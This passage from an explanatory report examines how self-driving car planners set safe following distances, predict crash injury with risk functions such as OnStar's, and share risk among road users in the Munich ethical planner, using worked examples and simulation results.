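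If the gap falls below d, the rear car must begin braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not start again while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the one in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses. Whenever the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the worst case, so the rear car either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. Apart from the chosen limits, the calculation uses only the two cars' speeds and the gap between them.

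### The judgements inside the parameters

The safe distance depends heavily on the values that someone chooses for the limits. The table changes one value at a time.

| Assumption | Safe distance |
| --- | --- |
| Values used above | 43 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
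| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |

Suppose an engineer sets B at 6, and a driver in front then brakes at 8. If the rest of the worst case also happens, the rear car will hit the front car at about 29 km/h. The lower setting does let more cars fit on the road. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,800 an hour at the shorter distance and 1,500 at the longer one. To decide whether the extra traffic is worth it, the engineer needs to know how often drivers brake that hard and what a 29 km/h crash does to the people in the cars. Setting B therefore involves estimating risk at the design stage, even though the rule contains only the resulting number.

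Choosing the other values raises similar questions. Setting the rear car's braking at 6 instead of 4 nearly halves the distance, but the car must then brake harder in every dangerous situation, and the formula has no term for whiplash or for a driver behind who fails to stop. A motorcyclist hit from behind at 29 km/h would also suffer much more than a car's occupants would. If an engineer left motorcycles more room for that reason, the model would again depend on a judgment about harm.

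Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the values. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would allow different values for wet or icy roads, but the car must then identify the road surface. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a critique of RSS, points out that using the same worst-case distance on dry, flat pavement as on an icy hill would produce a car few people want to use.

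The formula gives a distance of more than 200 metres if ice limits the rear car's braking to 1 m/s² while the front car is still on dry road. The critique also describes how a change in conditions can make a situation unsafe even though every vehicle was following the rules.

Current standards adopt the idea of explicit assumptions but do not guarantee safety. IEEE 2846-2022, which the engineering association IEEE (2022) lists as active, sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. It does not cover errors in perception or prediction, according to IEEE's working group page. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding values for the assumptions. An approved amendment to the main standard was still listed as awaiting publication. According to Mobileye, an industry alliance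 in China went further and based a 2019 standard on RSS itself.

### A legal duty to each road user

Gerdes later returned to the problem with co-authors from Ford. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) treats driving as a social contract whose terms are already in the law. The car owes a duty of care to each road user separately, and it may not break its duty to one person to help another. It may break the traffic code to avoid an imminent collision only if no lawful manoeuvre would work and doing so puts nobody else at risk.

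The planner applies these principles with three boundaries around the car. The outermost is for passengers' comfort. The middle one is the duty-of-care envelope, the smallest distance that counts as reasonable care. This distance can vary with speed, weather and whether the other party is a pedestrian or a vehicle. The innermost is the collision envelope, the car's outline plus a margin for sensor error. D'Amato and colleagues interpret harm as a collision "independent of severity", so the planner compares only distances.

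If a pedestrian steps out and the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid them. If another car is coming and the swerve would enter its duty-of-care envelope, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it may hit the pedestrian. This rule abandons the 2016 ranking, under which the car would have hit the other vehicle instead. It gives a better result in the 80 km/h example, but a worse one if the car would still hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h after braking and would only scrape the oncoming car by swerving.

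| Choice of collision | Ranked rules | Duty of care | Probably less harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian at 5 km/h, or head-on crash at 80 km/h | Head-on crash | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Pedestrian at 50 km/h, or scraping an oncoming car | Scrape | Pedestrian | Scrape |

D'Amato and colleagues accept that their principles "do not guarantee optimal outcomes". They argue that people in the oncoming car have a right not to be drawn into someone else's crash, and that the public may trust a car more if it does not weigh one person's worth against another's. Their case is strong when the swerve could kill someone, but weak when it would only dent a car door.

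The law that D'Amato and colleagues rely on is also less strict than their principles. Under the necessity defence, a driver can justify breaking the law to prevent a greater harm. Florida's version requires the harm avoided to outweigh the harm caused, which means comparing their severity. D'Amato and colleagues reduce this comparison to whether a collision occurs, because they don't believe cars can accurately predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead, and because a driver who swerves without being able to tell what harm will follow may be negligent.

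They also consider RSS's following distance much larger than the law requires, because it is meant to guarantee that no collision happens. Extra distance can remove a means of escape. If the envelope around an oncoming car is too large, the planner will reject a swerve that would have missed both that car and a pedestrian.

The necessity defence can also cover harm that doesn't involve a collision. D'Amato and colleagues quote a Californian judge who said, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". But their exception applies only to imminent collisions, so a robotaxi carrying a bleeding passenger would keep to the speed limit. Their principles might have helped Fulop more. Under them, when someone unreasonably enters the duty-of-care envelope, the car should try to restore the distance within a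 reasonable time, which would mean moving away from an attacker whenever it had a clear path.

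## Automatic crash notification: predicting injury once the impact has been measured

D'Amato and colleagues doubted that a car could predict the severity of a collision several seconds ahead. Predicting injury just after a collision is easier, and ordinary cars already do it. OnStar is General Motors' emergency call service. When a car equipped with it crashes, sensors measure the impact and software estimates the chance that someone inside is severely injured. GM's *How OnStar predicts injuries before paramedics arrive* (2025) explains that an adviser combines this estimate with what the occupants report, so that emergency services can decide how many ambulances to send and which hospital to use.

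The accuracy of these systems is a rough upper limit on how accurately a self-driving car could predict injury before a collision, because a planner using the same kind of model would have to forecast the impact that OnStar's sensors measure.

### Building an injury risk function

An injury risk function is a curve, fitted to past crashes, that gives the probability of an injury of a given severity. Kononen, Flannagan and Wang published the first OnStar model in 2011, using ten years of American crash records. Enriquez and Lee built a similar model for NHTSA in *Predicting Severe Injury in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2017), using records of 13,146 vehicles. Investigators had inspected each vehicle and crash scene. Every vehicle had either changed speed by at least 15 mph or deployed an airbag, and none had rolled over.

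Enriquez and Lee counted a vehicle as a severe case if anyone in the front seats had an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more. TRISS uses the same score, and one injury rated 4 is enough to reach 16. About 2% of the vehicles were severe cases after the sample was weighted to match crashes nationally.

Logistic regression turns these records into a formula of the same form as TRISS, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b)). Here P is the probability of a severe case and

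b = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the crash and each β is its coefficient. The coefficients are the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Most of the facts are answers to yes-or-no questions, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The main exception is delta-v, the change in the vehicle's velocity during the impact, which enters the model as the natural logarithm of its value in miles per hour.

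Suppose a car has a single frontal impact with a delta-v of 30 mph (48 km/h) and everyone is wearing a seat belt. With Enriquez and Lee's coefficients,

b = −14.4707 + 3.5073 × ln 30 + 1.0557 (front) − 1.4283 (belts) = −2.91

and P is 5.1%. The table changes one fact at a time.

| Change to the example | Change in the formula | Chance of a severe injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 5.1% |
| SUV instead of a car | Add −0.7507 | 2.5% |
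| More than one impact | Add 0.5392 | 8.5% |
| Delta-v of 40 mph | ln 40 replaces ln 30 | 13.0% |
| Someone not wearing a belt | Remove −1.4283 | 18.5% |
| Impact from the left | 2.6775 replaces 1.0557 | 21.5% |

Delta-v has the most influence. Doubling it multiplies the odds of a severe injury (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) by about 11.

Enriquez and Lee's model has no input for age, which a car's crash sensors cannot record. OnStar's advisers ask the occupants their ages. In Wang, Kohoyda-Inglis and colleagues' *Second Generation AACN Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm* (2017), having someone aged 55 or over in the car multiplies the odds by about 3.3. As a rough guide, that would raise the 5.1% in the example to 15%. Having a woman in the car multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and that effect was not quite statistically significant.

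### Where to set the threshold

A hospital needs a yes or a no, so the designers must choose the risk of severe injury above which the system raises an alert. An American expert panel recommended 20%. Sensitivity is the share of severe cases that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of other cases that don't.

With a threshold of 20%, Enriquez and Lee's model had a specificity of 99% but a sensitivity of only 26%, and it missed 59% of the vehicles in which someone died. Lowering the threshold to 0.8% raised sensitivity to 91% but cut specificity to 60%. Because severe injuries are rare, only about 4% of the vehicles above that lower threshold would have a severely injured occupant.

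Enriquez and Lee recommend a threshold of 0.8%, roughly the lowest at which the value of the lives saved still exceeds the cost of treating lightly injured people at trauma centres. But in their own figures the net benefit is greatest at 6%, at about $3 billion a year, compared with $0.2 billion at 0.8%. Lowering the threshold from 6% to 0.8% would save about 180 more lives a year at about $22 million each, although they value preventing a death at $6.7 million. Someone could reasonably choose 0.8% anyway, but they would be putting a much higher value on a life than Enriquez and Lee do.

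### How accurate the systems are

All the OnStar results in this table use the 20% threshold.

| Model and test | Severe cases detected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First OnStar model (2011), national records | | 40% | 98% |
| First OnStar model, Michigan crashes | 7 of 11 people | 64% | 94% |
| Second OnStar model (2017), same crashes | 8 of 11 people | 73% | 93% |
| Seat-by-seat OnStar model (2020), Michigan crashes | 14 of 24 people | 58% | 94% |
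| Subaru's models, tested in 2026 | 23–25 of 44 deaths | 52–57% | Above 90% |

The first three rows are now out of date, and the rise from 64% to 73% came from detecting one more person. When age and sex were added to the first model, it detected 7 of the 11 vehicles with a severely injured occupant in the same Michigan crashes, up from 5, but its false alarms rose from 20 to 32.

OnStar's next model predicts injury for each seat separately. Owen, Joyner and colleagues (2021), in *Occupant-Based Injury Severity Prediction*, designed it partly because earlier versions assumed a driver, which a self-driving car may not have. In their validation, its sensitivity was 80% for people in the front seats. Owen, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Field Assessment of GM/OnStar Occupant-Based Injury Severity Prediction*, followed more than 1,700 people in Michigan crashes and found a lower sensitivity of 58%.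 They had only a police officer's injury rating for most of these people, so some cases may be misclassified.

*Validation of Vehicle-Based Injury Severity Prediction Using Crash Telemetry Data* (Ejima, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest field test. Only one of their 56 Michigan cases involved a serious injury, so they measured sensitivity on 102 cases from a national database of fatal crashes. Sensitivity rose to between 63% and 74% when they excluded crashes with several impacts, possibly because the direction of the force is hard to identify when a car is hit more than once.

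So the current systems are useful, detecting somewhat more than half of severe cases and raising a false alarm for fewer than one in ten of the others. Wang and colleagues report that paramedics' first two checks at the scene, of vital signs and visible injuries, together detect about 40 to 50% of severe cases. Comparing manufacturers is still difficult, because studies differ in what they count as severe and which crashes they include. ISO's *Road vehicles — Advanced automatic collision notification (AACN) systems* (2025) now sets out a common method for building and testing the algorithms. According to *Interobserver variability in preclinical assessment of collision variables following traffic accidents*, call centres cannot make such predictions from eCall, Europe's compulsory system, because it sends no medical or occupant-specific information.

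### Right on average and wrong about one person

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often injuries happen, but it can still be wrong about every individual car. Suppose a quarter of the cars given a 5% risk contain someone over 55, and that having such an occupant multiplies the odds of injury by 3.3. The risk is then about 10% in those cars and 3.3% in the rest. A model that ignores age gives them all 5%, which matches the group's average but is too low for the cars with an older occupant and too high for the others.

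Calibration can also fail when a model built on old crash records is applied to newer cars. In the 2023 field study, the model estimated at least a one-in-five risk of severe injury for each person who triggered an alert, but only about one in eight was severely injured. Wang and colleagues had also found fewer severe injuries than they expected, and suggested that newer cars protect people better than the cars in the records.

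The inputs may not match either. Enriquez and Lee trained their model on investigators' estimates of delta-v, which can be up to 23% lower than a car's own recorder measures. If a recorder measures 30 mph, an investigator might have estimated 23 mph. The model gives a risk of 5.1% at 30 mph and 2.1% at 23 mph.

Some factors that affect injury are outside the model. Owen and colleagues describe a belted 42-year-old driver who was severely injured when an object came through the windscreen. The predicted risk was 0.5%. That prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, since one severe injury is expected in every 200 such crashes. Another driver, aged 86, apparently had a medical emergency before the crash and died. The predicted risk was 19.4%, just too low for an alert.

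The opposite error happened in Japan, where a system called D-Call Net sends its estimates to hospitals with emergency helicopters. Kiuchi, Shinohara and Ishikawa (2023), in *In-Depth Accident Study on D-Call Net Vehicles by Medical Engineering Collaboration*, investigated a car that struck a barrier at a motorway junction at 128 km/h. The system estimated a 100% chance that the driver had died or been seriously injured, but the driver was unhurt. The barrier, which was designed to absorb impacts, spread the deceleration over more than a quarter of a second, at around 15 g. The same change in velocity within a tenth of a second would have produced about 40 g.

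Of the 20 people in the Japanese study whose injuries were known, 17 had only minor injuries or none. This proportion overstates how often the system gives false alarms, because manufacturers tended to share data on crashes with high predicted risks.

Delta-v measures how much a car's velocity changed but not how abruptly. *Data-Driven Calibration of Vehicle Pulse Index Parameters* (Mei, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the whole deceleration record, which a car has only once the crash is over, and models the occupant as a weight on a spring, with some slack for the seat belt. On 1,703 frontal crashes, this method reduced a measure of missed serious injuries by 21% compared with delta-v alone, with false alarms held to 5% or less.

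### One second before the impact

Before a collision, a car has to forecast delta-v. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) points out that it can be estimated from the conservation of momentum. If two vehicles meet head-on and stay together, the change in the first one's velocity is

Δv₁ = v × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where v is the speed at which they approach each other and m₁ and m₂ are their masses. Two cars of 1,500 kg closing at 60 mph would each have a delta-v of 30 mph, as in the worked example. If the other vehicle actually weighs 2,500 kg, the car's delta-v is 37.5 mph and the risk to its occupants is 10.6%, about twice as high. A camera can recognise a large vehicle, but it can't weigh the load.

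Mass also affects delta-v in rear-end crashes. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) found that the delta-v of the car in front was only weakly correlated with its earlier speed and how hard it had braked. Some of the crash data gave delta-v only for the car behind, so the researchers converted it to the front car's delta-v using mass ratios drawn from other crashes.

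The closing speed and the moment of impact are also forecasts, since either driver may still brake or steer. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) counts a prediction as a failure if its collision speed is off by more than 2.5 m/s or its collision time by more than 0.25 seconds. In the worked example, a speed error of 2.5 m/s would change the estimated risk from 5.1% to 3.7% or 6.9%, which is tolerable.

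The timing error can be worse. A car crossing at 10 m/s travels 2.5 metres in a quarter of a second, so an impact predicted behind the rear wheel could land on the driver's door. The same paper separately counts collisions that the software failed to predict. These are more dangerous because the car may do nothing to avoid them.

Researchers often narrow the problem to make it manageable. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) calls estimating injuries in arbitrary crashes "highly complex" and considers only crashes in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another. Even then, the researchers could not calculate the injury directly, so they fitted the probability of a severe or fatal injury to past crashes, using the impact speed, the point of impact and whether the other vehicle was a car or a bicycle.

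The people are harder to observe than the vehicles. A car can detect whether its own passengers are belted, and a robotaxi could ask their ages when they book, but it has no such information about the people in an oncoming car. Posture can also change during the crash. In another of Kiuchi and colleagues' cases, a lorry hit a stationary car from behind and pushed it head-on into a second lorry. The first impact tilted the two back-seat passengers backwards, and during the second impact their lap belts probably caused their serious abdominal and spinal injuries. D-Call Net estimated a 94% risk for the driver, which brought a doctor 22 minutes sooner, but it made no estimate for the back-seat passengers.

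Some of these gaps would not affect a planner's choice. If every available path endangers the same passenger, that passenger's age multiplies the odds of injury by the same factor on each path, so the safest path stays the same. The gaps matter when the paths endanger different people. In Wang and colleagues' model, the odds of severe injury in an identical impact are about 14 times as high for an unbelted occupant over 55 as for a younger, belted one. A car would have little chance of telling them apart through an oncoming car's windscreen in the last second.

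## The Munich planner: harm calculated while driving

A planner can estimate injury without knowing anyone's age, and one research planner does so for every path it considers. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They developed the software at the Technical University of Munich and released it as open source. They worried that passengers want cars that protect them above everyone else, which gives manufacturers a reason to build such cars.

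Geisslinger's dissertation on the same planner, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives the example of a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk, and moving towards the lorry raises the risk to the car's passengers. Every position in the lane divides the risk between them, even if the car's designers never considered how to divide it.

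### From sampled paths to a choice

The planner repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. Sample possible paths for the next two seconds, by combining different sideways movements with different target speeds.
2. Predict where other road users will go. A neural network uses up to two seconds of their past positions and a map of the road. It outputs a most likely position for each future moment, with a two-dimensional bell curve around it.
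3. Compute the probability of a collision at each moment of each path, which is roughly the share of the bell curve that falls inside the car's own outline.
4. Estimate the harm that the collision would do to each party, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Multiply probability by harm and keep the highest value along the path. This gives one risk per road user per path.
6. Sort the paths into four levels of validity: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid.
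7. Score the paths in the best level that has any, and drive the one with the lowest cost.

In step 5, the planner keeps the highest value because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent. Adding them would count one collision many times.

The collision probabilities account only for uncertainty about what other road users will do, not for errors in detecting objects or locating the car itself. The bell curves also extend past the edge of the road into places where a vehicle could not be, and Geisslinger notes that this makes the planner underestimate the probability of a collision.

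Estimating harm takes little computing time. On a single core of a laptop processor, the added calculations of risk and responsibility took about 1.6 milliseconds per path, including about 0.4 for the harm formula. Predicting other road users' movements took 85 milliseconds in a typical scene, regardless of the number of paths. The prototype was too slow to evaluate a hundred paths every tenth of a second, but Geisslinger expected parallel processing to fix that. He had not yet run the planner in a real car.

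### The harm formula

The planner first estimates delta-v for each party. For road user A, struck by road user B,

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other. In a head-on collision it is the sum of their speeds.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, who is standing still, at 50 km/h.

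| | Calculation | Delta-v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 1,500 / 1,575 × 50 | 47.6 km/h |
| Car | 75 / 1,575 × 50 | 2.4 km/h |

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the car and the pedestrian move off together after the impact, though a pedestrian may be thrown forward or go over the roof. But it shows that their masses hardly affect the result. If the car weighed 3,000 kg, the pedestrian's delta-v would be 48.8 km/h. The other vehicle's weight was a serious unknown in a crash between two cars, but a pedestrian's delta-v depends almost entirely on the car's speed, which the car can measure and control.

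The second formula converts delta-v into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

OnStar uses this kind of curve too. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to records from the Crash Report Sampling System, an American database run by NHTSA. They fitted one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people, who suffer more harm at the same delta-v. The term c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw data, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the passenger's side, because somebody is always in the driver's seat. A planner using those figures would have favored hitting the passenger's side, so the researchers gave the two sides equal values.

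H is the probability of an injury rated MAIS3+, so a value of 0.3 means a 30% chance of a serious injury. A broken hip and a death both count as serious. Unlike the robot in *I, Robot*, which considered only survival, this planner doesn't distinguish survival from death once an injury is serious. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this because they did not want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability. The disadvantage is that H can barely increase at high speeds. If H is already 0.95, a faster impact can add at most 0.05, even if it doubles the chance of death. The curve also never quite reaches zero, so it may exaggerate the harm of very gentle contact.

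The planner also ignores age, gender and quality of life, in line with ethics committees and the law in many countries. This makes its harm estimates somewhat less accurate, since older people are more easily injured. But Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or gender anyway, or always count how many people are present. He adds that sensors have more trouble detecting small people, such as children. A planner that ignores age can therefore still treat children worse, because of detection errors made before it calculates harm.

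### How accurate the harm estimate has to be

Suppose two paths each carry a risk of hitting the same cyclist.

| | Path A | Path B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of collision | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Harm if it happens | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Risk | 0.006 | 0.005 |

A planner that minimises risk takes path B. If the harm on path B is really 0.07, its risk is 0.007 and path A is better. The break-even point is 0.06, and an error of that size is easy to make. In Enriquez and Lee's crash-notification model, the chance of a severe injury rises from 5.1% at a delta-v of 30 mph to about 6% at 31.5 mph. (That model is for people in cars, and cyclists are harder to predict.)

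The two risks are so close here that choosing the wrong path adds little risk. A car that ignored harm and minimised the probability of a collision would take path A, which is only slightly riskier. It would choose differently from the Munich planner only when the harms differ by a larger factor than the probabilities. In this case, the harm on path A is six times as great, and a collision on path B is five times as likely. If the harm on path A were 0.60 instead, the harm estimate would matter much more, and only a much larger error would reverse the choice.

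### Four ways to share risk

Once the planner has a risk for everyone on every path, it has to decide how to trade one person's risk against another's. Its risk cost combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight. J_B is the average risk to all road users, so a planner using only this term would minimise total risk, as a utilitarian would. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so minimising it favours equality. J_M is the largest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. J_R reduces the weight given to people responsible for the danger.

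The next table gives invented figures for the car between the lorry and the cyclist. It leaves out the lorry driver, who is in little danger.

| | Close to the cyclist | Close to the lorry | Slowly past the cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.010 × 0.40 = 0.0040 | 0.0075 × 0.40 = 0.0030 | 0.060 × 0.10 = 0.0060 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.010 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 0.015 × 0.20 = 0.0030 | 0.050 × 0.04 = 0.0020 |
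| Average risk (J_B) | 0.0021 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 |
| Difference in risk (J_E) | 0.0038 | 0 | 0.0040 |
| Largest harm | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Minimising average risk puts the car close to the cyclist, equality puts it close to the lorry, and priority for the worst-off makes it slow down. The planner adds the costs from these three principles, so its choice depends on their weights. It also depends on γ, which scales the harm figures down to about the size of the risks. With equal weights, the car slows down if γ is 5 and moves towards the lorry if γ is 6. Geisslinger set γ by experiment to get the scaling right, but its value can also change who bears the risk.

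The responsibility term gives each person a number r, at least 0 and less than 1, and removes that share of their risk from the average. The planner works out which places each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user is partly responsible for it. Drivers of heavy vehicles always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles create more danger. One aim is to discourage people from stepping in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop.

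Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. This is true only if J_R is divided by the number of road users, as J_B is, but the printed formula omits this division. With two road users and r = 0.6, putting the responsible person in more danger would lower a path's cost under the printed formula.

Judging responsibility also requires information the car doesn't have. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly is different from one who is running for their life, but the planner would treat both as breaking the same rule.

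Geisslinger also considered choosing a path at random, which some people regard as fair. He rejected it because it would be hard to defend a car that identified a best path and then drove a different one.

### A limit on risk

The planner applies the maximum acceptable risk as a separate rule when it sorts the paths. It can choose a path above the limit only if no path is within it, and it then ignores comfort and progress and minimises only the risk cost. In one simulated scene, the car overtook a slow scooter when it had no limit, but stayed behind when the limit was one in ten million.

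Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the risk limit. They think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility, as it already does implicitly through speed limits. In the dissertation's simulations, a lower risk limit was not always safer. Total harm fell from 15.21 with no limit to 12.00 with a limit of 1 in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 with a limit of 1 in a million. Geisslinger explains that driving slowly or stopping could cause more accidents because the other vehicles in the simulation do not react to the car.

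### Results from 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios. One used the principles described above, a selfish one minimised only its own risk, and a standard one did not consider risk. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were deliberately dangerous. The scenarios are much harder than ordinary driving. In a 2023 competition using scenarios from the same collection, the winning planners solved only 36% in one phase and 50% in the other.

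The original paper weighted the principles equally and compared the 100 highest risks under each planner. The risk to the car itself was similar with the Munich planner and the selfish planner, but the Munich planner put others at less risk, especially vulnerable road users. But in simulated accidents, the two planners did about the same amount of harm to third parties, meaning everyone outside the car.

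For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey. The survey had nine questions, each offering two ways of dividing risk between two people. The average of 247 usable responses gave 53.5% of the weight to total risk, 34.7% to the worst-off and 11.7% to equality. Most respondents were men, many were in their twenties, and opinions varied widely. Geisslinger accepts that averaging such different views produces a compromise rather than a consensus.

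The table shows the total harm from accidents for the planner with these weights and for planners that each used a single principle. Vulnerable road users are also counted among the third parties.

| Planner | Car's occupants | Third parties | Vulnerable road users | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Munich, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
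| Lowest total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Since harm here is a probability of serious injury, these totals are roughly the number of seriously injured road users to expect. Compared with the selfish planner, the Munich planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91, or more than half. Harm rose by 0.51 for the car's own occupants and by 1.07 for people in other vehicles. The added harm to people in other vehicles therefore offset most of the reduction for pedestrians and cyclists, and overall harm fell by only 2%.

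Minimising total risk, the simplest principle, did about as well as the combination of principles, with slightly less harm overall and almost the same harm to vulnerable road users. Giving priority to the worst-off did badly on its own because it ignores probability, so the planner will accept a likely collision to avoid a slightly worse one that is very unlikely. It harmed vulnerable road users more than selfish planning did.

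These differences come from a small number of simulated accidents, and the harm totals are estimates from a model. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, so they sometimes drove into the back of the car when real drivers would have braked. This also meant that avoiding a collision was always up to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues could not test the responsibility principle.

The results also depend on the settings. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, ran the original planner in 2,000 scenarios from the same collection and got a total harm of 22.35. They then gave extra weight to total risk and improved the prediction network. Total harm fell to 18.16, and the car completed 78% of the scenarios instead of 71%, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. They suspect the extra weight on total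 risk caused the rise, but they changed the prediction network at the same time, so it is hard to be sure.

None of these experiments included the planner that follows from Gerdes and Thornton's argument, one that minimises the probability of a collision and ignores harm. The selfish planner is a poor substitute because hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h changes the car's own speed by only 2.4 km/h, so the planner gives little weight to avoiding the pedestrian. A planner that minimised collisions would give as much weight to avoiding a pedestrian as to avoiding a lorry. It might have achieved much of the Munich planner's improvement without any estimate of harm, and a rule that put pedestrians and cyclists first might have achieved more.

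### Kirchmair and Paulo's criticism

The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo criticised how the planner uses ethical theory. Their objection, as summarised by Tolksdorf and colleagues, is that the planner takes some of the principles out of context and that the principles may directly conflict in certain situations.

Both points are fair. Three principles lead to three different paths for the car between the lorry and the cyclist. Rawls's principle is probably the clearest example of one taken out of context. He wanted a society's basic institutions to favour its worst-off members over their whole lives, which is very different from choosing a steering angle by the worst injury that could follow.

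In his dissertation, Geisslinger responds to the point about conflict by arguing that the principles have to be combined, because each one alone sometimes gives an unreasonable result. A planner that followed only equality, for example, would choose the same high risk for two people over low risks that differ slightly. He presents his planner as a first suggestion and an improvement on existing software, and doesn't claim that it is ethically complete. His argument explains why a planner might need several principles, but it doesn't justify any particular weights, and in his own simulations the combination had no clear advantage over minimising total risk.

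In their 2025 book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, Paulo and Kirchmair themselves avoid the information problem by setting probabilities aside and asking whom a car should save when the deaths are certain. Hölzer, who reviewed the book, objects that lawmakers would still have to decide how much probabilities matter and how to weigh injuries of different severity. The Munich planner at least includes a way to settle both questions. Hölzer thinks a car facing a crash should brake by default and not swerve, which would make most of these calculations unnecessary.

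Hölzer also found a probable mistake in the book that matters for interpreting surveys like Geisslinger's. Paulo and Kirchmair report that most people in one study wanted a car to save the larger group even when they could choose to treat everyone equally. Hölzer says the study's supplementary data appear to show the reverse, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and 17.9% choosing to save more lives. Geisslinger's survey offered only two options per question, so the strong support it found for minimising total risk might have been weaker if respondents had been able to decline to choose.

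### Risk that differs by road user

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the Munich planner calculates risk only from the car's point of view. They say it ignores two asymmetries, one of which is that a collision can be much worse for one party than for the other. This criticism seems unfair, because the planner's delta-v formula gives a velocity change of 47.6 km/h for the pedestrian and 2.4 km/h for the car.

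The other asymmetry really is missing. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot has an exact plan of its own path, but the other driver doesn't know where the car is going. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate two risks for each pair of road users, one from the car's uncertainty about the other road user and one from that road user's uncertainty about the car.

The researchers tested an egoistic planner, which minimised risk to its own car, an altruistic planner, which minimised risk to everyone else, and a collective planner, which minimised the average of the two. The collective planner accepted slightly more risk for its own car in exchange for less risk to everyone else. The altruistic planner had the worst results overall. It put its own car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

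In one example, the egoistic car turned left at a junction ahead of another vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let it pass. In another, the collective car had to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers had a good idea of what it would do, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back when they did not. In the junction scenarios, which made up 547 of the study's 683, the collective car travelled only about 1% less far than the egoistic one.

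It is hard to find out what other drivers expect. Tolksdorf and colleagues set these uncertainties by hand, at three levels, because models that predict a car's movements from someone else's point of view are still at an early stage. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so a surprised driver could not swerve or brake, and what drivers knew could not change whether a crash happened. The study shows that a planner can take this kind of risk into account and that doing so changes how it drives, but it can't show that fewer people would be hurt.

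### Harm in planners that learn from data

The Munich planner uses a neural network to predict what other road users will do, but it chooses its path with formulas that anyone can read. Commercial cars increasingly learn to choose their paths from data, and it is much less clear where an estimate of harm would fit in. It could be part of the reward a system learns from, a separate check on the paths it proposes, or part of the tests engineers run before release. Human driving data may also contain some information about harm, since people usually give a cyclist more room than a bollard. A system that imitates human drivers could learn to do the same without any measure of injury.

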